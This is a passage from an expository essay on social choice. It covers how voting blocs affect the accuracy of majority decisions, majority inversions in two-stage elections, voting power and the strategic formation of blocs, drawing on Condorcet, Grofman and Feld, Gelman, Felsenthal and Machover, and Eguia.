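The blocs discussed so far copy a leader, but a faction can also choose its position by an internal vote. Estlund suggested in the 1989 exchange that the accuracy a faction gains this way might make up for its lost independent votes, though he thought nobody had studied the question thoroughly.

A crowd can be much more accurate if each bloc takes an internal majority vote instead of copying a leader. With seven blocs of 143, each bloc is then right about 88 percent of the time, and at least four of the seven are right about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when they copy. Estlund was right that the way a bloc reaches its decision matters a great deal. The same people would still do a little better by voting separately, which makes the majority right 99.9 percent of the time.

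Grofman and Feld replied with a group of nine, all independent and with equal competence. At a competence of 0.6, the results are:

| How the nine decide | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| One direct majority vote | 73.3% |
| Three groups of three, then a majority of the groups | 71.6% |
| Five form a bloc and vote among themselves | 68.3% |
| Blocs nested inside blocs, with two people in control | 60.0% |

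With three groups of three, the result differs from a direct vote only when two groups split two to one for the same side and the third is unanimous for the other, so that four votes beat five. Since each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the five are right more often than the four, but such splits are not common enough to reduce accuracy much. Grofman and Feld calculate the loss as 27p⁴(1 − p)⁴(2p − 1), where p is each voter's chance of being right. This is never much more than two percentage points.

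A majority bloc of five reduces accuracy more because the other four votes can't change the result. With better voters, accuracy drops by a similar amount, but mistakes increase by a larger factor. At a competence of 0.8, accuracy falls from 98.0 to 94.2 percent, so the group makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

The worst arrangement is a series of nested blocs. Two people control a bloc of three, the three control a bloc of five, and the five control the whole group of nine. With more layers, the same two people could control a group of any size. Two people who settle their disagreements with a coin toss are exactly as accurate as one, so the whole group does no better than an average member.

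These comparisons assume that the voters were independent before anyone formed a bloc. If some of them already copied one another, grouping could help. Pivato cites a 1986 argument by Guillermo Owen that a two-stage majority can be more reliable than a direct one when votes within a subgroup are correlated. Suppose five of the nine copy one leader and the other four vote independently. In a direct vote the leader decides, and the group is right 60 percent of the time. If the copiers shared one vote, the group would have five independent votes and be right 68.3 percent of the time.

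### When some voters are better judges

No arrangement of blocs can beat a direct vote among independent, equally good judges, because simple majority voting is already the best way to combine their votes. Suppose both answers seem equally likely at the start. A vote for an answer from someone with competence p multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1 − p), so a competence of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5 and a competence of 0.9 multiplies them by 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds, and picks the answer with the larger total. When all voters have the same competence, they get the same weight, and this rule becomes simple majority voting.

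The same reasoning has an odd consequence, which List, in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces to Condorcet. If you know the voters' competence, the probability that the majority is right depends only on how many votes it won by. At a competence of 0.6, a result of 6 to 3 and a result of 501 to 498 are equally good evidence, and each leaves the majority about 77 percent likely to be right. (In practice, a result as close as 501 to 498 would be a reason to doubt that the voters were that competent.)

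If competence varies, a direct vote is not the best rule, and a bloc can improve on it. In another of Grofman and Feld's examples, the nine voters are three experts with a competence of 0.9 and six others with a competence of 0.6. Simple majority voting is right about 91 percent of the time. The best rule gives each expert a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, and is right about 97 percent of the time. Under these weights, if the experts split two to one, the other six can overrule the two only if all six side with the third.

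A bloc can come close to this rule. If the three experts form a majority bloc with two of the others and vote among themselves, the group is right about 94 percent of the time, more often than in a direct vote. But if five of the six weaker judges form the majority bloc, accuracy falls to about 68 percent. A bloc helps only if it shifts influence towards the people who judge best, and Grofman and Feld think that most blocs would not.

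Following one person is sometimes nearly the best policy. If one member has a competence of 0.9 and the other eight have 0.6, the group should follow the one unless at least seven of the eight disagree. Grofman and Feld print six, but the correct number under their own weights is seven. All these rules require the group to know who the good judges are, and people forming a faction may choose their allies for other reasons. Weighting votes by competence also gives up anonymity, because the result then depends on who cast each vote.

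### Below one half

So far, every voter has been more likely to be right than wrong, but Waldron stressed that the theorem reverses when competence falls below one half. If 1,001 independent voters each have a competence of 0.45, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. If the same people instead form seven blocs that copy leaders of equal competence, the majority is right about 39 percent of the time. Blocs help here because they make the result more erratic, so the correct answer wins by chance more often.

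Condorcet thought that people could do worse than a coin toss if prejudice pushed them towards the wrong answer. He also warned that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, so on many questions its members would be more likely to be wrong than right. Waldron saw that adding people to an assembly improves its accuracy only if their competence is high enough, but that adding them may itself lower the average competence.

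Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that the majority's accuracy in a very large group of independent voters depends on the voters' average competence. As the group grows, accuracy approaches 1 if the average stays above one half and 0 if it stays below. Small groups can break this rule. In one of their examples, three voters have a competence of 0.8 and two are always wrong. The average is only 0.48, but the majority is right 51.2 percent of the time, because that is how often the three good judges are all right.

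A person's competence also varies from one question to the next. Someone who is right about most criminal cases will probably be wrong about the case with the stray hair, and so will everyone else on the jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Across cases in general, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their errors aren't independent because they share misleading evidence. Their errors may be independent within a single case, where the evidence is fixed, but their competence in that case may be below one half, and then a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

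Condorcet's remedy was to let an uneducated public vote directly only on matters such as security, liberty and property, where he thought people's own interests would inform them well enough. For most other questions, he wanted them to elect a smaller and more knowledgeable body. Waldron replied that this works only if voters choose representatives who know more than they do, rather than people who merely share their prejudices.

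## How can a bloc turn a minority's wish into the majority's decision?

When votes record what people want, a bloc can produce a result that most people oppose, even though there is no correct answer for it to miss. The bloc of five among nine people, for example, passed a proposal that only three of the nine supported. In larger groups, a proposal can pass this way with an even smaller share of support.

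### Just over a quarter of the voters

In a two-stage majority vote, each group first decides by internal majority, then casts its whole weight for the winner. Suppose 10,201 people belong to 101 groups of 101. An option wins if it carries 51 groups, and it needs 51 supporters to carry each one, so 2,601 people, or 25.5 percent of the total, can be enough. As the groups become larger and more numerous, this minimum falls towards a quarter, because the option needs just over half the members of just over half the groups.

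A single bloc can have the same effect. If 51 of the 101 members of a legislature form a binding bloc, any 26 of them who agree can control the bloc, and through it the legislature. If those 26 also have a binding agreement, 14 of them can control the legislature. When groups are large, each stage roughly halves the share of people needed to win. With groups of three, each stage cuts that share by a third, so 4 people out of 9 can win, then 8 out of 27, then 16 out of 81.

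An option can win with so few supporters only if they form bare majorities in the groups they carry and are absent from all the others. Less extreme cases arise more easily. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2021), in *Asymptotic probability of majority inversion under a general binomial voting model*, give an example of what they call a majority inversion, using three states of 100 voters each. The Blue side wins the first state 60 to 40 and the second 70 to 30, but loses the third 10 to 90. It carries two of the three states with only 140 of the 300 votes.

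Inversions happen because the size of each group's margin doesn't count in the second stage. Gelman describes a bloc that divides 10 to 8 internally and then votes 18 to 0, turning a margin of 2 into one of 18. Suppose this bloc votes for a bill in a chamber of 35, and the other 17 members oppose it by 12 to 5. The bill passes by 23 votes to 12, although 20 of the 35 members are against it.

### Why the two methods disagree one time in five

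To study how often a two-stage majority and a direct vote would give different results, researchers commonly suppose that every voter tosses a fair coin. Nobody thinks people vote like this, but the assumption favours neither side and makes the calculation possible. We also suppose that there are many groups, all large and the same size.

For each group i, xᵢ is the number of votes for A minus the number for B, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. In a large group, xᵢ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A wins the direct vote if T, the sum of the xᵢ, is positive.

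Let sᵢ be +1 if A carries group i and −1 if B does. A wins the two-stage vote if S, the sum of the sᵢ, is positive. Each sᵢ also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between xᵢ and sᵢ is the average of their product. That product is the size of the group's margin, regardless of who won. If the margins follow a bell curve, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.798. Because the groups are independent, T and S have this same correlation.

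With many groups, T and S together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. If their correlation is ρ, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Their signs correspond to whether an arrow in a random direction points forwards or backwards along each of two axes separated by the angle arccos(ρ). The signs differ when the arrow lands in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. Here ρ = 0.798, so the angle is about 37 degrees. The two wedges cover about 74 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the two methods disagree 20.6 percent of the time.

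Kaniovski and Zaigraev credit the exact formula for this limit to a 2016 paper by Kikuchi. The rate is a little lower with fewer groups. In *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (2002), Feix, Lepelley and colleagues calculated a rate of 16.2 percent for three states and 18.1 percent for five.

The two methods disagree because groups' margins differ in size. If every margin were the same size, the correlation would be 1 and the methods would never disagree. Feix and colleagues also tried a model in which a state's support for A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In that case the correlation is √3/2, so the derivation above gives a disagreement rate of exactly one in six. Their simulations gave about 16.5 percent.

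The one-in-five rate applies to coin-flip elections, which are extremely close. Among the 10,201 people in 101 groups, the two-stage method satisfies only about eight fewer people on average than a direct vote does. Inversions become rare when one side has a clear lead. In another of Feix and colleagues' simulations, support varied between 51 states over a range of 20 percentage points. The more popular side lost about 7 percent of the time when its average support was 52 percent, but only about 1.5 percent when it was 53 percent.

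A national lead offers much less protection if the groups have lasting differences. Suppose each voter in the three-state example has a 60, 70 or 10 percent chance of supporting Blue, depending on their state. In a large electorate, Blue would then win almost every election with about 47 percent of the vote.

### Elections won with fewer votes

Feix and colleagues list several national elections in which the winning side had fewer votes than its main opponent:

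| Election | Winner's vote | Opponent's vote | Electors or seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1876 | 48.0% | 51.0% | 185 to 184 |
| United States, 1888 | 47.8% | 48.6% | 233 to 168 |
| United Kingdom, 1951 | 48.0% | 48.7% | 321 to 295 |
| United States, 2000 | 47.9% | 48.4% | 271 to 267 |

Britain had another in February 1974, and in 2016 Donald Trump won the US presidency with a share of the popular vote about two percentage points lower than Hillary Clinton's.

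Of the ten closest US presidential elections between 1824 and 2000, three were inversions. At a rate of one in five, we would expect two, and Feix and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement. But ten elections are too few to be strong evidence. If the true rate were one in ten, there would still be a 7 percent chance of three or more inversions.

The 2000 election is also weaker evidence against winner-take-all voting than it seems, because unequal representation was enough to change the result. Each US state gets two electors in addition to those based on its population, which gives small states disproportionate weight. Feix and colleagues calculate that without these extra electors, Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush by 225 to 211, even with nearly every state still giving all its electors to one candidate.

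A less famous case shows the effect of one large bloc more clearly. In 2001, the 18 towns around Caen, in northern France, chose a joint council of 70 seats. The left won 54 percent of the vote across the area but only 26 seats. The city of Caen had 26 seats of its own and voted for the right by about 58 percent to 42, counting only those two sides, and all 26 went to the right. If Caen had divided its seats in proportion to its votes, the left would have had about 37 of the 70 seats and controlled the council. (The comparison is a little rough, because small towns used a different voting method from large ones.)

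### What a direct majority gets right

On a yes-or-no question, no voting method satisfies more people on average than a direct majority vote. Gelman gives a short proof. For any set of preferences, a decision satisfies the people who wanted it, so choosing the side with more people satisfies at least as many as choosing the other side. Since this is true for every set of preferences, it is also true on average, however likely each set is.

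When nine people vote by coin flip, a direct majority vote satisfies 5.73 of them on average. Voting in three groups of three satisfies 5.63, and voting with a binding bloc of five satisfies 5.44. In *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, Felsenthal and Machover (1999) measure how badly a two-stage system performs by the average difference between the size of the majority and the number of people who agree with the decision. This mean majority deficit is about 0.1 for the three groups and 0.3 for the bloc.

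The proof assumes that people vote for what they want and that satisfying one person counts as much as satisfying another, so it doesn't show that a direct majority produces the most total welfare. Suppose nine neighbours vote on whether to allow a late-night bar. Five value it at €10 each, and the other four would each pay €30 to avoid it. The bar wins five to four, but the gains total €50 and the losses €120.

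A bloc could even improve the outcome here. If the four opponents persuaded one supporter to join them in a binding bloc, the bloc would decide four to one against the bar, and its five votes would then defeat it. The minority would get its way, and the neighbours would be €70 better off in total than if the bar had opened. But this would be luck, because the bloc's internal majority vote doesn't measure how much people care either. If the five supporters had each valued the bar at €50, the bloc would still have defeated it and left the neighbours much worse off in total.

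Requiring a larger majority sometimes helps. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) shows that if losses from a change are always g times as large as gains, the best threshold is g/(g + 1) of the vote. Losses are three times as large as gains in the original bar example, so the bar should need three quarters of the vote, or seven of the nine neighbours. With seven supporters, gains would total €70 and losses €60, but with six, gains would total €60 and losses €90. This works only if the ratio is the same for everyone and somebody knows it.

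### How much weight should a bloc have?

In a chamber where each member has one vote, a binding bloc casts as many votes as it has members. It may not deserve that many, because some of its members may disagree with how it votes.

Barberà and Jackson consider a union of countries in which one representative votes for each country, and look for the voting weights that would give citizens the most total satisfaction on average. If 62 percent of a country's people want yes and 38 percent want no, a yes decision gives the country a surplus, or net gain, equal to 24 percent of its population, provided everyone cares equally. The union would ideally add up these actual surpluses, but it learns only each country's yes or no, so the best it can do is give each country a weight equal to its average surplus. This result requires preferences to be independent across countries.

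The right weight for a bloc of n people therefore depends on why they vote together. If they decide independently and then all vote with the bloc's majority, their average surplus is about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n. If they all want the same thing, the surplus is n. If they all obey a leader whose wishes are unrelated to theirs, the average surplus is 1, which is the leader's own vote. The right weight for a bloc of 100 people could be 8, 100 or 1, but an ordinary count always gives it 100.

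Barberà and Jackson illustrate the problem with three countries, two with one citizen each and one with three. Each citizen is equally likely to want either option, independently of the others. If weights are proportional to population, the large country always decides the outcome, and on average 1.5 more people are satisfied than dissatisfied. This average rises to 1.75 if each country has one vote, and to 1.875 if citizens vote directly. A minority wins in six of the 32 possible sets of preferences under proportional weights, but in only two when each country has one vote.

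Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 because he wanted citizens of large and small countries to have equal voting power. Felsenthal and Machover later found that square-root weights also minimise the mean majority deficit when citizens vote independently. But Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues (2014), in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations*, found some federations of three unequal states where these weights don't make inversions as rare as possible. A rule can reduce the mean deficit by avoiding decisions that go against large majorities, even if it overrules small majorities more often.

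Opinions in a real country fall somewhere between complete independence and complete agreement. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in a block always agree, while different blocks are independent. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights grow roughly as the square root of population. With blocks of a million people, Germany would get a weight of 7.3 and France 6.2. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

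Barberà and Jackson compared these two versions with two sets of weights for the European Union's Council of Ministers. The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 were close to those for equal-sized blocks, while a draft constitution from 2003 used weights proportional to population. Which set was better depends on how opinions varied within each country. They thought it likely that small countries had fewer blocks than large ones, but that even Luxembourg and Malta had more than one. The best weights would then lie between those of the two versions.

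Even slight agreement among the members of a large group can greatly change how much weight the group should have. Suppose opinions within each group have a correlation of 0.01, and each group's margin still roughly follows a bell curve. A group of 10,000 should then have about 71 times the weight of a group of 100, compared with 10 times under the square-root rule and 100 times under proportional weights. *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter* (2014) reached a similar conclusion for votes on a range of policies rather than a simple yes or no. In its simulations, square-root weights worked well when voters were independent, but proportional weights did better when opinions clustered by group.

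The problem becomes harder when people in different groups also influence one another. One country's vote then contains information about what people in another country want, and Barberà and Jackson point out that the best rule may no longer be a fixed set of weights. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, keep fixed weights and look for those that bring the council's vote closest to a referendum. When voters influence one another only weakly, each group's best weight is a constant shared by all groups plus a term that grows as the square root of the group's population.

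Maximising total satisfaction can also mean treating people unequally. In the example with three countries, one vote each is still best if the large country has five citizens. But if it has seven, its average surplus is 2.19, more than the two small countries' combined weight of 2. The large country then decides everything, and votes cast in the small countries have no effect.

### Rousseau's factions and the weights of countries

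Bovens and Beisbart argue in *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation* that important parts of Rousseau's text don't fit Condorcet's theorem, a tempting explanation of his hostility to factions. They think a better explanation can also show why federations often give small countries more weight per person than large ones.

Surpluses may connect the two problems. A faction of 10,000 people who disagree among themselves might have an average surplus of only 80 votes if they vote separately. If they vote together, they add 10,000 votes to one side, and their disagreements aren't counted. This resembles Rousseau's complaint that factions make the differences fewer and the total less general. He wanted to get rid of factions, but a federation can't get rid of its member countries. It can instead give a large country less weight than its population would suggest, which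 corrects some of the exaggeration.

This account works even if there is no correct answer for voters to find, so it fits the passage in which Rousseau adds up private interests. It fits less well with his later claim that a vote is an opinion about the general will. It also gives no reason to object to a faction whose members all really want the same thing, since on this account such a faction deserves its full weight. Rousseau objected to those factions too, because they put their own interest ahead of everyone else's.

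It also doesn't fully support his advice to have as many associations as possible, all of similar size. Equal sizes remove the problem of choosing weights, at least if opinions are equally varied inside each association. But Beisbart and Bovens (2013) found in *Minimizing the Threat of a Positive Majority Deficit in Two-tier Voting Systems* that, for equal groups, the mean majority deficit is greatest when each group's size is close to the square root of the population. With 10,201 voters who each decide by coin flip, three equal associations would satisfy about five fewer people on average than a direct vote, and 101 associations about eight fewer. Adding more associations reduces the deficit only after that point, and the deficit reaches zero when each person is an association of one.

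## Why do people form blocs if blocs lower average influence?

People form blocs because a bloc can shift influence from the people outside it to its members, even though blocs never satisfy more people on average than a direct majority vote. But if enough people form blocs, even the members can end up with less influence than they started with.

### Voting power

Your voting power is the probability that changing your vote changes the outcome. This equals the probability that yes wins if you vote yes, minus the probability that yes wins if you vote no. Penrose proposed a measure of this kind in 1946, though most researchers name it after John Banzhaf, who proposed it again in 1965.

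Suppose everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. If your vote is decisive, you get the outcome you voted for. If it isn't, the outcome doesn't depend on you, and your coin matches it half the time. Your chance of being satisfied is therefore power + (1 − power)/2, which rearranges to

power = 2 × Pr(satisfied) − 1

A person with no power is still satisfied half the time, purely by luck.

The formula can fail if votes aren't coin flips. Gelman imagines a committee where 90 percent of the members vote yes. Those members all get what they want, but none of them could have changed the result alone, so nobody needs to win them over.

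### Nine voters in four arrangements

Gelman calculates voting power for nine coin-flipping voters who can form binding blocs:

| Arrangement | Power inside a bloc | Power outside | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

With no bloc, your vote is decisive when the other eight people split four to four. In a bloc of five, your vote is decisive when the other four members split two to two, and the votes of people outside the bloc never affect the result.

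In a bloc of three, your vote is decisive if your two partners disagree and the six people outside split 3–3 or 4–2, so that the bloc's three votes settle the matter. The first condition has a probability of one half and the second 50/64, so the probability of both is 0.391. An outsider's vote is decisive only if the other five outsiders split four to one against the bloc.

If nine voters form three blocs of three, your vote decides the outcome only when your two partners disagree with each other and the other two blocs also disagree. The chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so every voter has less power than they would if there were no blocs.

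### Why this is a prisoner's dilemma

Imagine that two groups of three within the nine are each deciding whether to form a bloc, while the last three people vote separately. The power of each person in your group would be:

| | The other group votes separately | The other group forms a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Your group votes separately | 0.273 | 0.156 |
| Your group forms a bloc | 0.391 | 0.250 |

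Your group does better by forming a bloc, whatever the other group does. The same is true for the other group, so both form blocs and everyone's power falls from 0.273 to 0.250. Gelman points out that this is an unusual prisoner's dilemma, because working together is the selfish choice. For all nine voters as a whole, the cooperative choice is to refuse to join a bloc.

The last three people also have a power of 0.250 once the two blocs exist. They would gain nothing by forming a third.

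### How big should a bloc be?

A pair gains nothing by voting together. If you vote alone, switching from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, and the same is true in a pair that votes separately when its members disagree. In a bloc of three, your vote has no effect half the time. The other half of the time, it switches all three votes and changes the margin by six. The average change is three, so you have one and a half times the influence you would have alone.

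Larger blocs can give each member even more power, up to a point. Felsenthal and Machover proved that a member's power equals their power inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in the whole chamber. As a bloc grows, each member has less influence inside it, but the bloc decides the outcome of more votes.

With n coin-flipping voters and a much smaller bloc of m, Gelman's approximation for a member's power is

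power ≈ √(2/(πm)) × [2Φ(m/√n) − 1]

The first factor is a member's power inside the bloc. The second is the chance that everyone else's votes are close enough for the bloc's m votes to decide the outcome. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The product is largest when m is about 1.4√n. Beyond that size, the bloc already wins most of the time, and extra members mainly reduce each other's power inside it.

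For 10,000 voters, the best size for a bloc is about 140 members. Each member then has a 5.7 percent chance of casting a decisive vote, compared with 0.8 percent if nobody had formed a bloc. The chance for each of the other 9,860 voters falls to about 0.3 percent. A bloc of 1.4 percent of the voters therefore cuts average power by more than half.

The outsiders have a reason to respond by forming their own blocs. If all 10,000 people join blocs of 100, everyone's power is about 2/(π√n), or 0.64 percent. This is more than the outsiders had, but a fifth less than everyone had at the start.

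These calculations assume that members have equal weight. In the European Union's Council of Ministers around 2000, countries had different numbers of votes. Felsenthal and Machover found that a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had more power than the sum of its members' separate powers, but that under any internal voting rule at least one of the three would have lost power by joining.

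### Do blocs keep forming and breaking up?

The nine voters can repeatedly form and dissolve blocs. Starting with no blocs, three people form one and raise their power from 0.273 to 0.391. The other six, now at 0.156, form two more blocs, which leaves all nine voters at 0.250. Everyone is then worse off than at the start, so they all agree to dissolve the blocs and return to 0.273. Any three of them then have the same reason as before to form a bloc.

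Everyone who agrees to a step in this cycle gains from that step. Gelman conjectures, but doesn't prove, that no arrangement will last if people always make whatever deal immediately increases their power. He suggests this could cause political instability even when nobody's preferences change.

In *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* (2006), Felsenthal and Machover replied that some blocs are stable. Among nine voters, a bloc of three is vulnerable because five of the six outsiders can form a majority bloc and leave it powerless. A bloc of six or seven has more members than it needs, so five of them would gain by expelling the rest. But a bloc of five can last because the other four cannot outvote it. They found that under simple majority rule, the only stable blocs contain just over half the members.

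This doesn't quite refute Gelman's conjecture. Three members of the bloc of five could form a smaller bloc inside it and each raise their power from 0.375 to 0.5. Felsenthal and Machover think the three would hold back, because the other two could break up the bloc and join three outsiders instead. But that takes foresight, and Gelman's conjecture is about people who consider only their immediate gain.

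They also call the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma incomplete. When eight voters form two opposing blocs of four, everyone has less power than before, and neither bloc wants to dissolve first. But any member can switch to the other bloc and give it a majority. Prisoners in the standard story can only cooperate or defect, and have no rival team to join.

### When blocs don't hurt outsiders

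If a decision requires more than a simple majority, a bloc can increase average power. Suppose five people vote and a proposal needs four votes. Each person has a power of 0.25. If three of them form a bloc that decides by internal majority, each member's power rises to 0.375, while the two outsiders still have 0.25 each. The four-vote requirement makes it hard for one person to change the outcome, but a bloc makes it easier because all three members vote together even when only two of them agree.

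Felsenthal and Machover suggest that something like this may explain a puzzle about the early European Community. Its founding treaty gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with 12 needed to pass most measures. Luxembourg's vote could never affect whether these measures passed, because the threshold and every other country's number of votes were even. But if Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands had privately agreed to vote together, following the majority among the three, Luxembourg would have had as much power as either of the other two. Belgium and the Netherlands would have lost no power, and the three large countries would have gained some. Felsenthal and Machover cite no record of such an agreement, so this is only a possibility.

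Power calculations seem to explain few real alliances. Felsenthal and Machover re-examined 77 governing coalitions and found only seven in which no member lost power compared with having no alliance. In 51 of the 77, the largest party could decide everything inside the coalition by itself. Parties often have to form a coalition because none has a majority alone, so the results might differ where alliances are optional.

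### What if votes aren't coin flips?

People who usually agree have little to gain from a bloc, at least in voting power. In a bloc of three, your vote matters only when the other two disagree. Under Gelman's approximation, joining increases your power only if they disagree more than a third of the time. If the other two each vote yes 90 percent of the time, independently, they disagree only 18 percent of the time, and joining cuts your influence nearly in half. A large bloc increases its members' power only if their leanings roughly cancel out.

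If people voted by coin flip, a state with 100 times as many voters would typically have a winning margin only a tenth as large, as a percentage of the vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. On their best-fitting curve, the margin is about half as large. They found similarly weak effects of size in elections for US state legislatures, Congress and European national governments. With n voters, the chance of casting a decisive vote therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n that coin flips imply.

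They attribute this to national and regional swings, which move many voters in the same direction at once. To check, they removed the national swings from presidential results in congressional districts and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. Margins were smaller in larger imaginary states, almost exactly as the coin-flip model predicts.

This evidence undermines the advice to form a bloc of 1.4√n, at least in a mass election. If swings also affect the members of a bloc of size m, the chance of a close vote inside the bloc falls roughly as 1/m, while the bloc's chance of deciding the election rises roughly in proportion to m. These effects cancel, so members gain little. Gelman's 2003 model was meant for legislatures, where he thought coin flips were a more reasonable starting point. The evidence also weakens the case for weighting countries by the square root of their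 population, since Gelman and colleagues found that proportional weights give voters roughly equal power.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that supports the older measures in a different setting. People traded votes in supervised online chat rooms, and two standard power indices reflected the power of blocks of votes better than the number of votes did. This shows that the indices can describe bargaining in small groups, but it doesn't contradict the evidence about large elections.

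### Getting the outcome you want

Eguia assumes that people care about getting the outcomes they prefer, whether or not their own votes are decisive. He also allows some people to be more likely than others to support a proposal. In this model, a new bloc never reduces its members' total satisfaction. It changes an outcome only by moving votes from the side its minority wants to the side its majority wants, so more members gain than lose.

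Even so, members may want to leave a bloc that helps them. In Eguia's chamber of 100, a bloc of 30 moderates and 10 conservatives defeats every bill that the 50 liberals support. Each moderate favours a third of the bills, so moderates in the bloc get their way two thirds of the time, twice as often as without it. But if one moderate leaves, she gets her way every time, because the bloc still defeats the bills she opposes and her vote gives the liberals the 51 they need to pass the bills she favours. Every moderate is therefore tempted to leave.

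A less demanding internal rule can solve this. Suppose the bloc votes together only when three quarters of its members agree. Exactly 30 of the 40 members oppose each bill, which is just enough. If a moderate who opposes a bill leaves, only 29 of the remaining 39 oppose it, which is too few. The others can then vote as they like, and the bill passes. Leaving would now reduce her success from two thirds to one third. Another solution is a contract under which the bloc forms only if everyone joins, so nobody can benefit from it without joining.

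Eguia finds that a party's most moderate members are the most likely to leave its bloc, and that extreme parties can sustain only small blocs. In his example, an assembly of 101 has two equal parties, and everyone else is equally likely to vote either way. If members support their party's side 55 percent of the time, each party can sustain a bloc of up to 31 under simple majority. At 70 percent the limit is 13, and at 90 percent it is three. When nearly everyone in a party agrees, the bloc will almost certainly vote the party's way without you, so you may as well stay out and be free to vote differently on the rare occasions when you disagree. This resembles Gelman's result that like-minded people gain no power from a bloc, although the two models measure different things.

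### Nine justices

Eguia also asked what would have happened if justices of the US Supreme Court had formed blocs. He took 419 non-unanimous decisions from 1995 to 2004, treated each justice's actual vote as their preference, and recalculated the outcomes. The table shows the net change in the number of cases that would have gone each justice's way, compared with having no blocs. The liberal bloc is Stevens, Ginsburg and Souter, and the conservative bloc is Rehnquist, Scalia and Thomas.

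| Justice | Liberal bloc only | Conservative bloc only | Both blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | +8 | −5 | −1 |
| Ginsburg | +6 | −9 | −5 |
| Souter | +2 | −13 | −5 |
| Rehnquist | −12 | +1 | −7 |
| Scalia | −6 | +13 | −1 |
| Thomas | −12 | +3 | −11 |
| O'Connor | 0 | +1 | +9 |

These numbers put the two groups in a prisoner's dilemma. Each group's three members all do better if they form a bloc, whatever the other group does. But when both blocs exist, all six members win fewer cases than they would with no blocs. Nobody wants to leave, because that would reduce their bloc to two members, too few to have any effect, and leave the other bloc unopposed. O'Connor, a moderate in neither bloc, benefits most and often decides the case when the blocs oppose each other.

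This supports the dilemma more strongly than the nine coin-flippers do, because it uses real patterns of disagreement and counts preferred outcomes instead of decisive votes. It is still hypothetical, and Eguia doesn't claim that any of the justices made such a pact. He also counts every case as equally important and assumes that the justices would have held the same views in blocs.

### Parties that benefit from dividing voters

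Voters may also end up in blocs because it suits the parties competing for their support. *Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi, 2026) models two identical parties that care only about power. Voters in the model can vote independently, but some become loyal to one party because its policies are closer to their views.

The key assumption is that each additional bit of power is worth less to a party than the last. Suppose half of the power is worth 70 percent as much as all of it. A party would then prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything, which is worth only 50 percent on average. If both parties offer the same policies, a scandal or bad economic news can send every voter to the same side, which makes the election much like that coin toss. If they offer different policies, each party can keep some loyal supporters even in a bad year.

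Both parties therefore benefit when voters on opposite sides of the middle move further apart. A party can also gain when only its opponent's supporters become more extreme. If voters on the far right move further right, the left-wing party loses little, because those voters supported it only when it was already winning easily. The right-wing party follows them to the right, which makes left-wing voters less likely to desert their own party. With several issues, parties also benefit when people's opinions on different issues are correlated, so that you can predict someone's view on immigration from their view on taxes.

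Bonomi cites evidence that polarised voters are less likely to punish their party for bad economic news, which fits this account but doesn't show that parties divide voters on purpose. In his model, the incentive to divide voters disappears unless extra power is worth less to a party the more it already has. Giving the larger party a bonus in seats or offices can weaken the incentive, because both parties then have more reason to compete for voters in the middle.

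## When does majority rule leave the same people losing every time?

Losing a vote is easier to accept if you might win the next one. But when people who agree on one issue also tend to agree on others, the same voters can lose again and again, even if everyone votes for what they want.

Suppose 101 people vote on a long series of yes-or-no issues, each deciding every vote by tossing a fair coin. Each person has about an 8 percent chance of casting a decisive vote, and so wins about 54 percent of the time. Over many votes, people's shares of wins become similar. After 100 issues, nearly everyone will have won between 44 and 64 times, and only about one person in 500 fewer than 40.

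Suppose that 51 of the 101 always agree, and the other 50 always want the opposite. The 50 lose every vote, even though each decision, taken alone, is a correct majority decision that satisfies more people than the alternative would have. All 101 people even have the same voting power by the coin-flip measure, because that measure doesn't depend on what they want.

### Same majorities, different losers

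The coin-flippers win slightly more often on average than the divided voters (54 percent of the time against 50.5), but only because coin flips usually produce majorities larger than 51. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, shows that the average depends only on how large the majorities are. A vote that 60 percent of people win adds the same amount to the average whoever they are, but whether the same people win each time greatly affects how the wins are spread.

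Suppose there are two issues, each with a 60 percent majority. Everyone wins 1.2 votes on average, but the wins could be spread in very different ways:

| How the two majorities overlap | Win both | Win one | Win neither | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people are in both | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.48 |
| The issues are unrelated | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.29 |
| They overlap as little as possible | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.16 |

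The last column shows Miller's measure of inequality, which is the average distance between a person's share of wins and the overall average. For two issues, it equals 2 × (share of people who win both) × (1 − average share of wins).

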